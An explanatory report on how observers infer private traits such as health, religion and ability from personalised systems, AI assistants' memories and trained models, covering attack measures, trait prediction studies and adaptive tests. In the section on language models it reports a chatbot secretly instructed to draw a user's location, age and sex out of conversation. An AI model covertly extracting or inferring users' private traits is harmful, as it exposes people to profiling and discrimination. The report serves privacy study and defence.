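# Inferring private user traits from personalised systems and trained models

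## What can leak, who can see it, and how leakage is measured

A personalised system, also called an adaptive system, produces outputs that depend on the information it holds about each user. A video service orders its catalogue by what a subscriber has watched. A tutoring program sets easier exercises for a pupil who has been struggling, and an AI assistant plans a trip around preferences it stored months earlier. Someone who sees these outputs can infer the stored information, and from it facts the user never chose to share, such as a health condition, religion or cognitive ability. Machine-learning models in general allow similar inferences, because their responses depend on their training records, many of which describe people.

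Computer scientists call such inferences attacks, even when no one breaks into a system. For example, a hotel clerk who correctly guesses a guest's illness from an ordinary booking email has carried out an attack. The neutral word for the person drawing the inference is "observer".

### Two stores of private information

Private information can be held in the user model, which concerns the person now using the system. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the user model as the user-specific state that a system derives or assembles from retained information to guide its decisions. It may be a readable profile, a list of remembered facts or a string of numbers that no human could interpret, as long as the system uses it to make decisions. A stored preference that never affects a decision cannot leak through the system's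 behaviour.

Real user models can contain quite intimate information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

The other store is a trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The information in them concerns the people in the training data, who may never have used the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists several attacks on this store. In membership inference, an observer judges whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, which can also target user models, the observer works out a person's unknown sensitive trait. Training data extraction recovers the records themselves.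 Membership alone can reveal something sensitive. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the records of HIV patients, where confirming that someone's record was included exposes their diagnosis.

Information can move from one store to the other. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that by September 2025 the major chatbot providers all trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, so a remark made to an assistant can end up in the parameters of a later model. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, observe that a formal privacy guarantee for a model's training data does not cover information that enters later through profiles, memories or connected tools. Mireshghallah and Li also surveyed 1,322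 privacy papers and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chat transcripts from direct exposure, while under 8% dealt with inference, agents that leak information, or piecing together public facts.

Some guesses about private traits require neither store. Anyone who knows a person's age, occupation and postcode can use published statistics to estimate their income fairly well. Statisticians call this imputation, which means predicting a missing value from known facts and population patterns. An attack on a model therefore reveals a leak only to the extent that it predicts the trait more accurately than imputation does.

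### Observers and their access

The least equipped observer is a bystander who glances at someone's screen on a train. Another user of a shared tablet sees more, because the recommendations stay on screen after the person they were meant for has left. An employer that supplies the software may be able to see which version of an interface each employee receives.

When an assistant writes on a user's behalf, the recipient of the message may also learn private facts about the user. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that emails a hotel to book a room for a user with diabetes, and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The email never mentions diabetes, but the recipient can infer it. This is called inferential leakage, as distinct from direct disclosure, where the output states the private fact. The recipient in this scenario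 is "honest but curious", meaning that they draw the conclusion but do nothing to provoke the disclosure.

An advertiser chooses the condition that decides who sees an advert. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) examines how visible interactions with the advert link identifiable people to that condition, and how repeated campaigns build up a history of these links for each person. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) considers an observer who sees only the stream of adverts shown to one person. Its method summarises the evidence from each browsing session, then combines the summaries, over two years of observation, into a demographic profile.

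Unlike other observers, the system's operator already holds the user model and does not need to infer traits from the system's outputs. The privacy concern is what the operator infers about users and how it reuses those inferences. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore distinguish a system's inferences about a user from what others can learn by watching the system's behaviour.

Observers also differ in how much access they have to the system. With black-box access, they see only outputs, sometimes in response to inputs they chose. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested assistants this way in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, giving their attacker only the generated text, without word probabilities or internal values. With partial ("grey-box") access, the observer has some inside knowledge, such as the model's architecture or a data set that resembles the training data. Full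 ("white-box") access covers everything, including the parameters and training data, and in a personalised system it would include the stored profile. Few real observers have full access, but NIST notes that testers assume it to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

With black-box access, how much an observer can learn depends heavily on whether they can choose the inputs. The bystander on the train sees only what happens to appear, whereas a business contact who can email somebody's assistant can ask it further questions.

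### From the trait to the output

Personalisation forms a chain:

trait → user model → output

A user's trait affects their behaviour, the system forms an estimate from that behaviour, and the estimate shapes what the system shows. Information about the trait can be lost at each step. The estimate may be wrong, and a given output may draw on only a small part of it.

Information theory sets a ceiling on what the last link can carry. Let T stand for the trait, U for the user model and O for the output. The mutual information I(T; U) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about T on average; it is zero when the two are unrelated. If the output depends on the trait only through the user model, then

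I(T; O) ≤ I(T; U).

Under the data-processing inequality, an output cannot contain more information about a trait than the user model it is computed from, because the procedure that produces the output can lose information about the trait but has no other source of it. If a system's estimate of ability is pure noise, no interface built on that estimate can reveal ability. The same limit applies to any number of outputs combined, provided the user model stays the same. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved a related result in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. They showed that, for any bounded measure of how bad a wrong guess is, the mutual information between private and disclosed data limits what an observer can gain, whatever method the observer uses.

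The condition "only through the user model" needs care in two cases. If a user mentions an illness in today's request, the answer may reflect it, so the request has to count as part of U. An observer may also have outside knowledge. For example, a colleague who has watched someone struggle with other software can combine that memory with what is on the screen and become more certain of the trait than the system is.

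The ceiling does not give the size of a particular leak. For that the observer needs Bayes' rule, which turns a prior probability and a piece of evidence into a revised probability. Suppose an application shows a simplified menu to 80% of users with low cognitive ability and to 10% of other users, and 20% of all users have low ability. Among 1,000 users, 200 have low ability and 160 of those get the simplified menu. Of the other 800, the system misjudges 80 and gives them the same menu. An observer who sees it on a stranger's screen is looking at one of 240 people, 160 of whom have low ability:

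P(low ability | simplified menu) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

A single observation raises the probability that the person has low ability from 20% to 67%. The full menu is also informative, because only 40 of the 760 people who see it (about 5%) have low ability.

The inequality concerns averages, and the same numbers show how a single observation can differ. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no trait with a 20% base rate is 0.72 bits. It falls to 0.30 bits when the full menu appears but rises to 0.92 when the simplified one does, because 67% is closer to even odds than 20% is. Averaged over all users, the menu still leaks a little over a quarter of a bit. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) works through similar cases, where the usual calculation gives a negative leak for a single observation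 even though the observer has plainly learnt something. A low average leak therefore doesn't protect a user whose own menu reveals the trait.

Before any observation, the odds that a user has low ability are 1 to 4. The simplified menu is eight times as likely to appear for a low-ability user as for anyone else, so seeing it once raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Seeing it again the next day rules out a fluke, such as a random trial of a new design, but otherwise leaves the probability near 67%. This is because the system uses the same stored estimate each time, and produces the same menu just as reliably for the 80 people it misjudged as for the 160 it judged correctly. Multiplying the odds by eight again would wrongly give 16 to 1, or about 94%.

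A different adaptation can add much more information. Suppose the application also slows its spoken instructions. Among people who already have the simplified menu, it does this for 60% of those with low ability and 15% of the rest. Observing the slow speech then multiplies the odds that a user has low ability by four, from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. The speech setting adds information only because it depends on something in the user model that the menu had not already revealed. If the same threshold switched on both features, the second would add nothing.

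Li and colleagues built an attack on AI assistants that chooses each new task based on earlier replies. For example, if an assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody has specified a diet, repeating the request mostly confirms that the first answer wasn't chance, while asking the assistant to arrange catering tests whether the same explanation, such as the user being vegetarian, holds for a different task. They scored attacks from 0 to 1 on how correct and complete the recovered facts were. The adaptive attack scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed sequence of requests, with about 15 follow-ups in both cases. The fixed sequence also varied its requests, which suggests that the difference comes more from choosing questions well than from variety.

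### Measuring an attack

Every measure of success has to start from the base rate, which is the share of the population with the trait and so how often a guess made without the system would be right. In the menu example it is 20%. Experiments on assistants can include the comparison in their design. Huang and colleagues generate replies for the same fictional user with and without the sensitive memories, count how often a reader names the condition in each case, and subtract the count without the memories from the count with them.

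Raw accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct, can badly mislead because it doesn't show how common a trait is (its base rate). For example, in a company of 1,000 people, 20 have a rare illness. An attack that flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 healthy colleagues, can be compared with two ways of guessing blind.

| Method | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
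| Guess "healthy" for everyone | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The attack | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |

The true-positive rate is the share of people with the trait whom the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. An attack can be less accurate than a method that learns nothing about anyone. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) found that always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three attribute inference attacks in three of four settings.

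Advantage corrects for how common a trait is. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined it for membership inference as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so any uninformed guess scores zero and a perfect attack scores one.

Advantage does not determine how confident an observer can be about one person, because that also depends on the base rate. The attack on the company has the same true-positive and false-positive rates as the simplified menu, yet only 16 of the 114 people it flags (14%) are ill, against 67% for the menu. Jebreel and colleagues criticise much of the literature on membership attacks on this point. They ask that at least 95% of an attack's positive calls be correct when 10% of candidates are members, which requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. Below that level, they argue,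 the person can plausibly deny the inference. That threshold is sensible for proof but seems too high as a general test of harm, since an employer can turn down an applicant on a 67% suspicion.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious risk to a few users. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. Testers can distinguish them by fixing a low false-positive rate, often 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate the attack achieves there. Most attacks give each person a score and flag those above a threshold, so the tester raises the threshold until only one in a thousand non-members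 is flagged, then measures the share of members still flagged. Carlini and colleagues tested a well-known membership attack this way. It was 60% accurate on an evenly balanced set of members and non-members, but it identified no members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Many evaluations now report both an overall accuracy figure and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy when false positives and false negatives are about equally serious, and the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate when false positives are more serious.

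The choice of measure can make a result look much larger or smaller. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to detect, from an assistant's routine replies, whether a particular memory about the user was present. Its advantage was 0.319, more than five times the 0.058 of an AI judge that looked for the memory in the wording. But the classifier had a false-positive rate of about 32% at that level of advantage. At the judge's false-positive rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14.0% of the memories, 1.7 times the judge's 8.2%.

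## How systems estimate private traits from behaviour and text

Few users tell a system their religion or take an ability test for it, so the system has to estimate such traits from what they do and write. Developers usually build the estimator with supervised learning. They recruit people whose trait they already know, record their behaviour, and reduce each record to numbers called features, such as the time spent on a page or the number of clicks. A program called a classifier then searches for a rule linking the features to the trait. Given a new user's features, it returns a category ("low ability") or a score, which the system can store in its user model.

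Researchers usually measure accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used as the test. The result is only informative if the test resembles real use, where the system estimates the traits of people who were not in its training data.

### Gaze, clicks and searches

Much of the work on predicting cognitive ability aims to help people read charts. Someone who is slow to compare shapes might benefit from highlighting that would distract a faster reader. Steichen, Carenini and Conati (2013), in *User-Adaptive Information Visualization*, tested whether a system could tell such readers apart by tracking their eyes. They measured perceptual speed (how fast a person makes simple visual comparisons) and visual and verbal working memory (how much a person can hold in mind and manipulate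 at once).

Thirty-five people answered questions about bar and radar graphs, such as how many courses a student had scored below average in. The researchers turned the eye-tracking data into 79 features, including how long the eyes rested on the legend and how far they jumped between points. For each ability test, they split the group at the median score into "high" and "low" halves, so a blind guess would be right about half the time. At its best, the classifier put people in the correct half 59.8% of the time for perceptual speed, 58.9% for visual working memory and 63.9% for verbal working memory.

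These results are better than chance but weak. The same eye movements were much better at predicting what people were doing. They identified which of three kinds of question someone was answering 76% of the time, compared with 48% for always guessing the most common kind. The ability predictions were most accurate after 20% to 40% of the data from each question, and Steichen and colleagues suggest that the demands of the task obscure the signal after that. In *Inferring user cognitive abilities from eye-tracking data*, a thesis from the same university, Wu judged accuracies of 59% to 65% "not of great practical significance" and achieved significantly higher accuracy by adding pupil size and the distance of the head from the screen.

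Few people own an eye tracker, but any website can log clicks. *Comparing and Combining Interaction Data and Eye-tracking Data for the Real-time Prediction* (2020) found that clicks and similar actions alone predicted users' abilities more accurately than always guessing the most common category. Gaze data was more accurate overall, but interaction data predicted several abilities better at the very beginning of a task.

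*Predicting Perceptual Speed from Search Behaviour* (Foulds, Suglia and colleagues, 2020) reports a much higher figure for web search. The researchers recorded 38 people making 575 queries in a collection of news articles. For each query they logged features such as its length, how many articles were opened and how often the mouse passed over an advert. Participants also took two short tests of perceptual speed, finding words containing the letter "a" and spotting pairs of numbers that did not match. The researchers again split the scores near the median, with 20 people in the low group and 18 in the high group.

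A decision tree (a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions) predicted a user's group on the word test with 75% accuracy from the behaviour around a single query. Accuracy rose to 86% when the tree used only the five most informative features, against a baseline of 50%. The five-feature version reached 83% on the number test.

There are good reasons to doubt that the method would do this well on people it was not trained on. Each person contributed about 15 queries, and Foulds and colleagues do not say that they kept all of one person's queries in the same part of the cross-validation. If they did not, the classifier could have identified people by their habits and reused their labels from the training data, without learning anything general about perceptual speed. They also seem to have picked the five features using the same data they tested the classifier on, which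 tends to inflate accuracy. The result also depends heavily on the choice of classifier. With the same five features, a random forest, which averages many decision trees and normally does at least as well as a single tree, reached 71%, and logistic regression reached 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

Some arithmetic shows how surprising 86% would be. A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If both the predictions and the test scores follow a bell curve, the accuracy of a median split is

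accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 64%, the best of the gaze results, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between predicted and actual scores, while 86% requires about 0.91. Yet the two tests of perceptual speed, taken by the same people in the same session, had a correlation of only 0.047 with each other. People with low scores on the word test clicked and hovered more than the others, while people with low scores on the number test did so less. A single query is unlikely to predict a test score almost perfectly when another test of supposedly the same ability barely predicts it at all. Accuracy for a new user is probably much closer to that of the gaze studies.

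Median splits also make accuracy hard to interpret. Scores on the word test ran from 7 to 40, and Foulds and colleagues put a person who scored 23 in the same low group as a person who scored 7. A person who scored 24, one word more, went in the high group. Readers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the mistakes fall on people near the middle, where the label means little, or on people at the extremes. The split also fixes the base rate at about one half. An employer or insurer looking for unusually low ability would be searching for a small minority, which is harder.

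It is also unclear whether these classifiers detect an ability or a passing condition. Liu, Crouser and Ottley (2020), in *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization*, distinguish cognitive traits, which they take to be stable throughout adulthood, from cognitive states such as mental load and emotion. Steichen and colleagues treat the characteristics they measured as long-term traits. Foulds and colleagues are less sure, and cite evidence that tiredness and depressive symptoms affect cognitive abilities. Both teams gave the tests and recorded the behaviour in one sitting, so a participant who had slept badly might have scored low and searched slowly for the same reason. Testing people on one day and observing them on another would help to distinguish an ability from a passing condition. The distinction matters for privacy because a system may keep a label of "low ability" after the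 condition that produced it has passed.

When a system adapts to its estimate of a user's traits, it changes the behaviour that it goes on measuring. *Improving prediction of user cognitive abilities and performance for user-adaptive narrative visualizations* points out that a classifier trained only on people who had received adaptive help would not learn the proper relationship between gaze and ability, because the help had changed where they looked.

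### Facebook Likes and other digital records

Laboratory studies observe people for an hour at most, whereas online platforms accumulate records over years. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had Liked a median of 68 pages. They built a table showing which of 55,814 Likes each user had. They then used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress each user's row to 100 numbers that captured the main patterns of taste, and predicted each trait from those numbers with simple regression formulas.

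For two-category traits, Kosinski and colleagues report scores of 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.82 for Christians and Muslims, and 0.88 for gay and straight men. Each score is the chance that, given one random person from each group, the formula ranks the two correctly. The paper describes the scores as percentages of cases classified correctly, which is easy to misread. In practice, a system rarely has such pairs to compare. In the sample, 4.3% of men were gay. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, a formula that scores 0.88 could flag about 65% of gay men while wrongly flagging 10% of straight men. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 28 gay men and 96 straight men, so fewer than a quarter of those flagged would be gay.

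Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay page. The formulas predicted which users were gay mostly from Likes of popular pages that were each slightly informative, so avoiding revealing pages is a poor defence.

Intelligence was among the predicted traits. For the 1,350 volunteers who had taken Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, so the Likes account for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in scores. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, guessing 100 for everybody gives a typical error of 15 points, and using the Likes reduces it to 13.8. If the formula predicts 106 for someone, the 95% range runs from about 79 to 133, so an observer learns very little about that person.

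By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.39 would mean 63% accuracy on a median split, almost the same as the best gaze result. If a company used a prediction this strong to flag the lowest-scoring tenth of users, about 26% of the people it flagged would actually be in that tenth, compared with 10% if it picked at random. This is poor evidence about any one user, but it would still be useful to an advertiser choosing among millions, who can tolerate being wrong about most of the people it selects.

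Records that build up slowly are better suited to predicting lasting traits than moods. When Kosinski and colleagues predicted life satisfaction from Facebook Likes, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with questionnaire scores. They suggest that the questionnaire picked up passing moods, while the Likes had built up over a longer period. Psychological tests are also imprecise. For the personality trait of openness, predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with test scores, but when people took the test twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50.

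These results do not show how much the Likes add to what ordinary imputation would give. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) test this for income in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. Among 2,623 Americans, predictions from Likes and status updates alone had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income. Adding Likes and status updates to a range of socio-demographic facts explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income. The evidence for intelligence is less clear. Panfilova and Turdakov (2024), in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, studied 1,358 users of the Russian network VK. Age was the most influential personal characteristic in their model of verbal intelligence, so the model was partly doing imputation.

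### What language models infer from text

Before large language models, software that guessed an author's traits generally had to be trained on texts by people whose traits were known, and most collections of such texts covered only age and gender. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a general-purpose language model can guess traits without this training. They gave the model a user's comments and asked it to guess the user's traits. One illustrative comment complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there make that unusual manoeuvre.

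In their main test, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 infer eight traits from 520 Reddit profiles. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%, from only 40 cases). They estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. These savings matter more than the accuracy, since a patient human could already make most of these inferences about one target but not about a million.

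The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own labels. The users had not stated their traits, so the researchers read each profile, recorded the traits they could infer, and kept only the labels they were at least quite certain of. This left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels, about a quarter. The figure therefore covers only cases where a human reader found good evidence, and does not mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of an average Reddit user's traits.

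After a commercial tool removed the places, ages, organisations and dates it detected in the text, GPT-4 still inferred the writer's location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%. A chatbot can also draw out personal details through conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated this by secretly instructing a chatbot to learn a user's location, age and sex, while a second program played the user and was told not to reveal them. The chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time.

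Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who also reported their own age, gender and country, so these labels did not have to be guessed. About 34.5% of the 1.24 million user messages contained personal information, and the median user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

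To test how well traits could be predicted without explicit statements, the researchers used Llama 3.3, a language model anyone can download, to remove messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also dropped people with very short histories, which left 1,057 users. Llama 3.3 then predicted the three traits from each remaining history. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a method finds more of the people in each category and wrongly assigns fewer people to it. The middle column shows the scores of a conventional classifier trained on word frequencies, writing style, topics and sentiment.

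| Trait | Always the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, but some of it required no subtle inference, since a history written in Portuguese points to Brazil. For age, the language model barely improved on the conventional classifier. For gender, it correctly classified 76% of users, while answering "man" every time would have been correct for 66%. It identified 181 of the 360 women and mistook 56 of the 697 men for women. With "woman" as the trait to detect, the true-positive rate was 50%, the false-positive rate was 8% and the advantage was 0.42. With only the first 5% of each history, the model already classified gender correctly for 73% of users.

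The mistakes followed a pattern. Of the 200 users whose country the model got wrong, it placed 113 in the United States or Britain, and it recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found recurring stereotypes. The model took technical questions as a sign that a user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American and current interests as a sign that they were young. A model's explanations do not always reflect how it reached its answers, but these were consistent with its errors. The model may therefore miss the real traits of a woman in Lagos who writes software and assign her false ones, which a system could still store and act on.

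A smaller group of 212 Indian users also donated their Google and YouTube histories, so Zaman and Garimella could compare sources for the same people. The scores are again weighted F1.

| Source | Age | Education | Vote in 2024 | Gender | Religion | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
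| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT messages were the best source for inferring age, education and voting, and searches were the best for gender, religion and income. Many people search YouTube for prayers and rituals, which makes religion easy to infer from those searches. But the high scores partly reflect who took part. 174 of the 212 users were men, so answering "man" every time would already score 0.74 for gender. The comparison includes no such baseline for religion. If the group resembled India as a whole, which is about four-fifths Hindu, answering "Hindu" every time would score about 0.71, the same as the model scored using ChatGPT messages.

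## How an adapted interface reveals the user's ability

Adaptive tests are the clearest example of how an observer can infer a stored estimate of someone's ability from what is on the screen, because researchers have published the rules for choosing the next question based on that estimate.

An adaptive test chooses each question to suit the test-taker, based on their answers so far. The GMAT business-school exam, the US nursing licence exam and the US military's aptitude battery all work this way, as Su, Choe and Chang note in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025). Tutoring software often uses the same statistical methods, according to *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021).

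### How a test chooses the next question

Item response theory places people and questions on a single scale. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each person has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. In the examples below, the average person has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so a person at 1.0 does better than about 84% of people. The ability score covers only what the test measures, which may be as narrow as vocabulary.

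A question that is far too easy or far too hard reveals little about the user's ability, because the answer is predictable. Fisher information measures how much an answer can improve the estimate of that ability. In the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the user answers correctly.

| Difficulty compared with ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
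| 3 units easier | 95% | 0.045 |
| 2 units easier | 88% | 0.105 |
| 1 unit easier | 73% | 0.197 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 unit harder | 27% | 0.197 |
| 2 units harder | 12% | 0.105 |

The information peaks at 1/4, where difficulty equals ability. The test doesn't know the person's true ability, so it uses the best estimate it has. In the idealised test that Chang and Ying (2009) analyse in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, a question exists at every difficulty and the next one always sits exactly at the current estimate:

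difficulty of the next question = current estimate of ability.

An adaptive test matches each question to its current estimate of the candidate's ability, so anyone who knows the difficulty of the question on the screen also knows that estimate. The marks reveal much less, because strong and weak candidates both get about half of their questions right, though the strong candidates receive harder ones. Hiding the score from an onlooker who can see the questions therefore protects very little.

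### Working back from a series of questions

Suppose an observer sees four test questions with difficulties 0, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0. The test raises the difficulty after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one, in steps that shrink from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3 as its estimate of the user's ability settles.

| Question | Difficulty | Change | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | The test starts at average ability |
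| 2 | 0.8 | Up 0.8 | The first answer was right |
| 3 | 1.3 | Up 0.5 | The second answer was right |
| 4 | 1.0 | Down 0.3 | The third answer was wrong |

The observer has inferred three answers without seeing them, and knows that the current ability estimate is 1.0. The observer can't infer the fourth answer until the fifth question appears.

Frederic Lord's original 1971 proposal for adaptive testing grew out of a method of shrinking steps like this one. Chang and Ying study a procedure that re-estimates ability after each answer by maximum likelihood, choosing the ability that makes the answers so far most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.

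That property lets an observer recover answers from this kind of test too. A question set exactly at the current estimate adds one half to the expected number of correct answers. A correct response adds one to the actual number, so the estimate must rise until the expected and actual numbers are equal again. A wrong response adds nothing, so the estimate must fall. Each change in difficulty therefore reveals whether the previous answer was right.

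The opening questions are an exception. While every answer is correct, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is not finite, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. The test therefore raises the difficulty by preset amounts until the first mistake. If the first three questions had difficulties 0, 0.8 and 1.3 and the answers were right, right and wrong, the first finite estimate would be 1.44. The fourth question would then be harder than the third, even though the third answer was wrong. An observer who assumed the simple up-and-down rule would conclude that the third answer was right. An observer who knew the real rule could check which pattern of answers produces 1.44.

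The path also shows how much confidence the estimate deserves. Information adds up across questions, and a well-targeted question contributes about 1/4, so n questions contribute about n/4. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is one divided by the square root of the total information:

standard error ≈ 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n.

The standard error is about 1.2 after three questions, so the estimate of 1.0 in the example is hardly better than a guess. After 20 questions, the standard error is about 0.45. If the estimate were still 1.0, the 95% range would run from about 0.1 to 1.9, or from slightly above average to the top 3% of people.

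In a population where ability has a standard deviation of 1, estimates with a standard error of 0.45 have a correlation of about 0.91 with true ability. An observer could use them to place about 87% of people in the correct half of the population, upper or lower, by ability. Estimates from gaze, clicks or Facebook Likes were far less precise, with a correlation of around 0.4 with measured ability.

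An observer who sees only one question near the end of the test gets almost the same estimate of the user's ability as one who watches from the start. The difficulty of question 20 reflects all 19 earlier answers, and one more answer moves the estimate by only about 2/20, or 0.1. Watching from the start also reveals the individual answers, which can matter more than the estimate when the test concerns health. Su and colleagues note that many medical questionnaires are adaptive. A patient whose questionnaire moves from climbing stairs to getting out of a chair has probably just reported trouble with stairs.

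### What the observer has to know

To recover the exact estimate, the observer needs to know the difficulty of each question and the rule that selects the next one. Test providers usually keep both confidential, but an observer who can take the same test could learn a good deal about the rule by deliberately giving right or wrong answers and noting which question comes next.

In real adaptive tests, a question's difficulty shows only approximately what the test estimates the candidate's ability to be. The question bank is limited, so the test has to use the nearest difficulty available. Many tests also use models that account for guessing and for how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker candidates. In those models, the most informative question is not always the one whose difficulty is closest to the candidate's ability.

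A limited question bank protects individual answers better than it protects the overall estimate. If the question difficulties are half a unit apart, the difficulty shown can differ from the estimate by up to 0.25. This rounding raises the observer's standard error only from 0.45 to about 0.47. But by the twentieth question each answer moves the estimate by about 0.1, so the difficulty may stay the same for several questions in a row, and the observer then can't tell which answers were right.

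Choosing questions partly at random makes them reveal less about the user's ability. Su and colleagues compared the usual rule, which always picks the most informative question, with one that picks at random but favours informative questions. They simulated 100 sessions at each level of the trait. On a 120-item empathy questionnaire, the usual rule used only 8 different items for the first five questions, while the random rule used all or nearly all 120. On a 50-item time-management questionnaire, both rules had the same average error of 0.95 after ten questions.

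Su and colleagues wanted to stop people from memorising and sharing questions, and did not measure privacy. The small loss of accuracy they found may also not carry over to ability tests, where difficulties vary widely. Suppose a test drew questions evenly from difficulties between −3 and 3, without using its estimate of ability. The choice of questions would reveal nothing about ability, but each answer from an average person would supply only about 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25, so the test would need about 33 questions to be as precise as a fully adaptive test with 20.

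Researchers have studied whether test-takers themselves can infer how they are doing from an adaptive test. The American testing organisation ACT (2018) describes a strategy for tests that let candidates change earlier answers, in which a candidate takes an easier-seeming question as a sign that the previous answer was probably wrong. Wise (1997), in *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty*, tested the skill this requires in groups of 77 and 62 undergraduates and found that they were not very good at telling which questions were harder. In a third study, with 243 statistics students, using the strategy only on guessed answers raised scores slightly, while using it on every pair of consecutive questions lowered them.

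Live tests gave similar results. Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002), in *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, taught candidates two such strategies for an adaptive vocabulary test. The trained candidates gained less from reviewing their answers than candidates who reviewed in the ordinary way, largely because they misjudged which words were harder. In a follow-up, *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005) compared six strategies. Even the best, which gave candidates some information about how consistently the test selected its questions, produced no average gain.

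These failures show that an observer without the difficulty values would struggle to recover individual answers. They are weaker evidence that the observer would struggle to estimate the candidate's overall level. Consecutive questions late in a test may differ in difficulty by only 0.1, which is hard to judge by eye, but the questions given to a weak candidate and a strong one can differ by several units. For example, a parent looking over a child's shoulder can probably tell primary-school arithmetic from algebra.

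### Hints, buttons, text and menus

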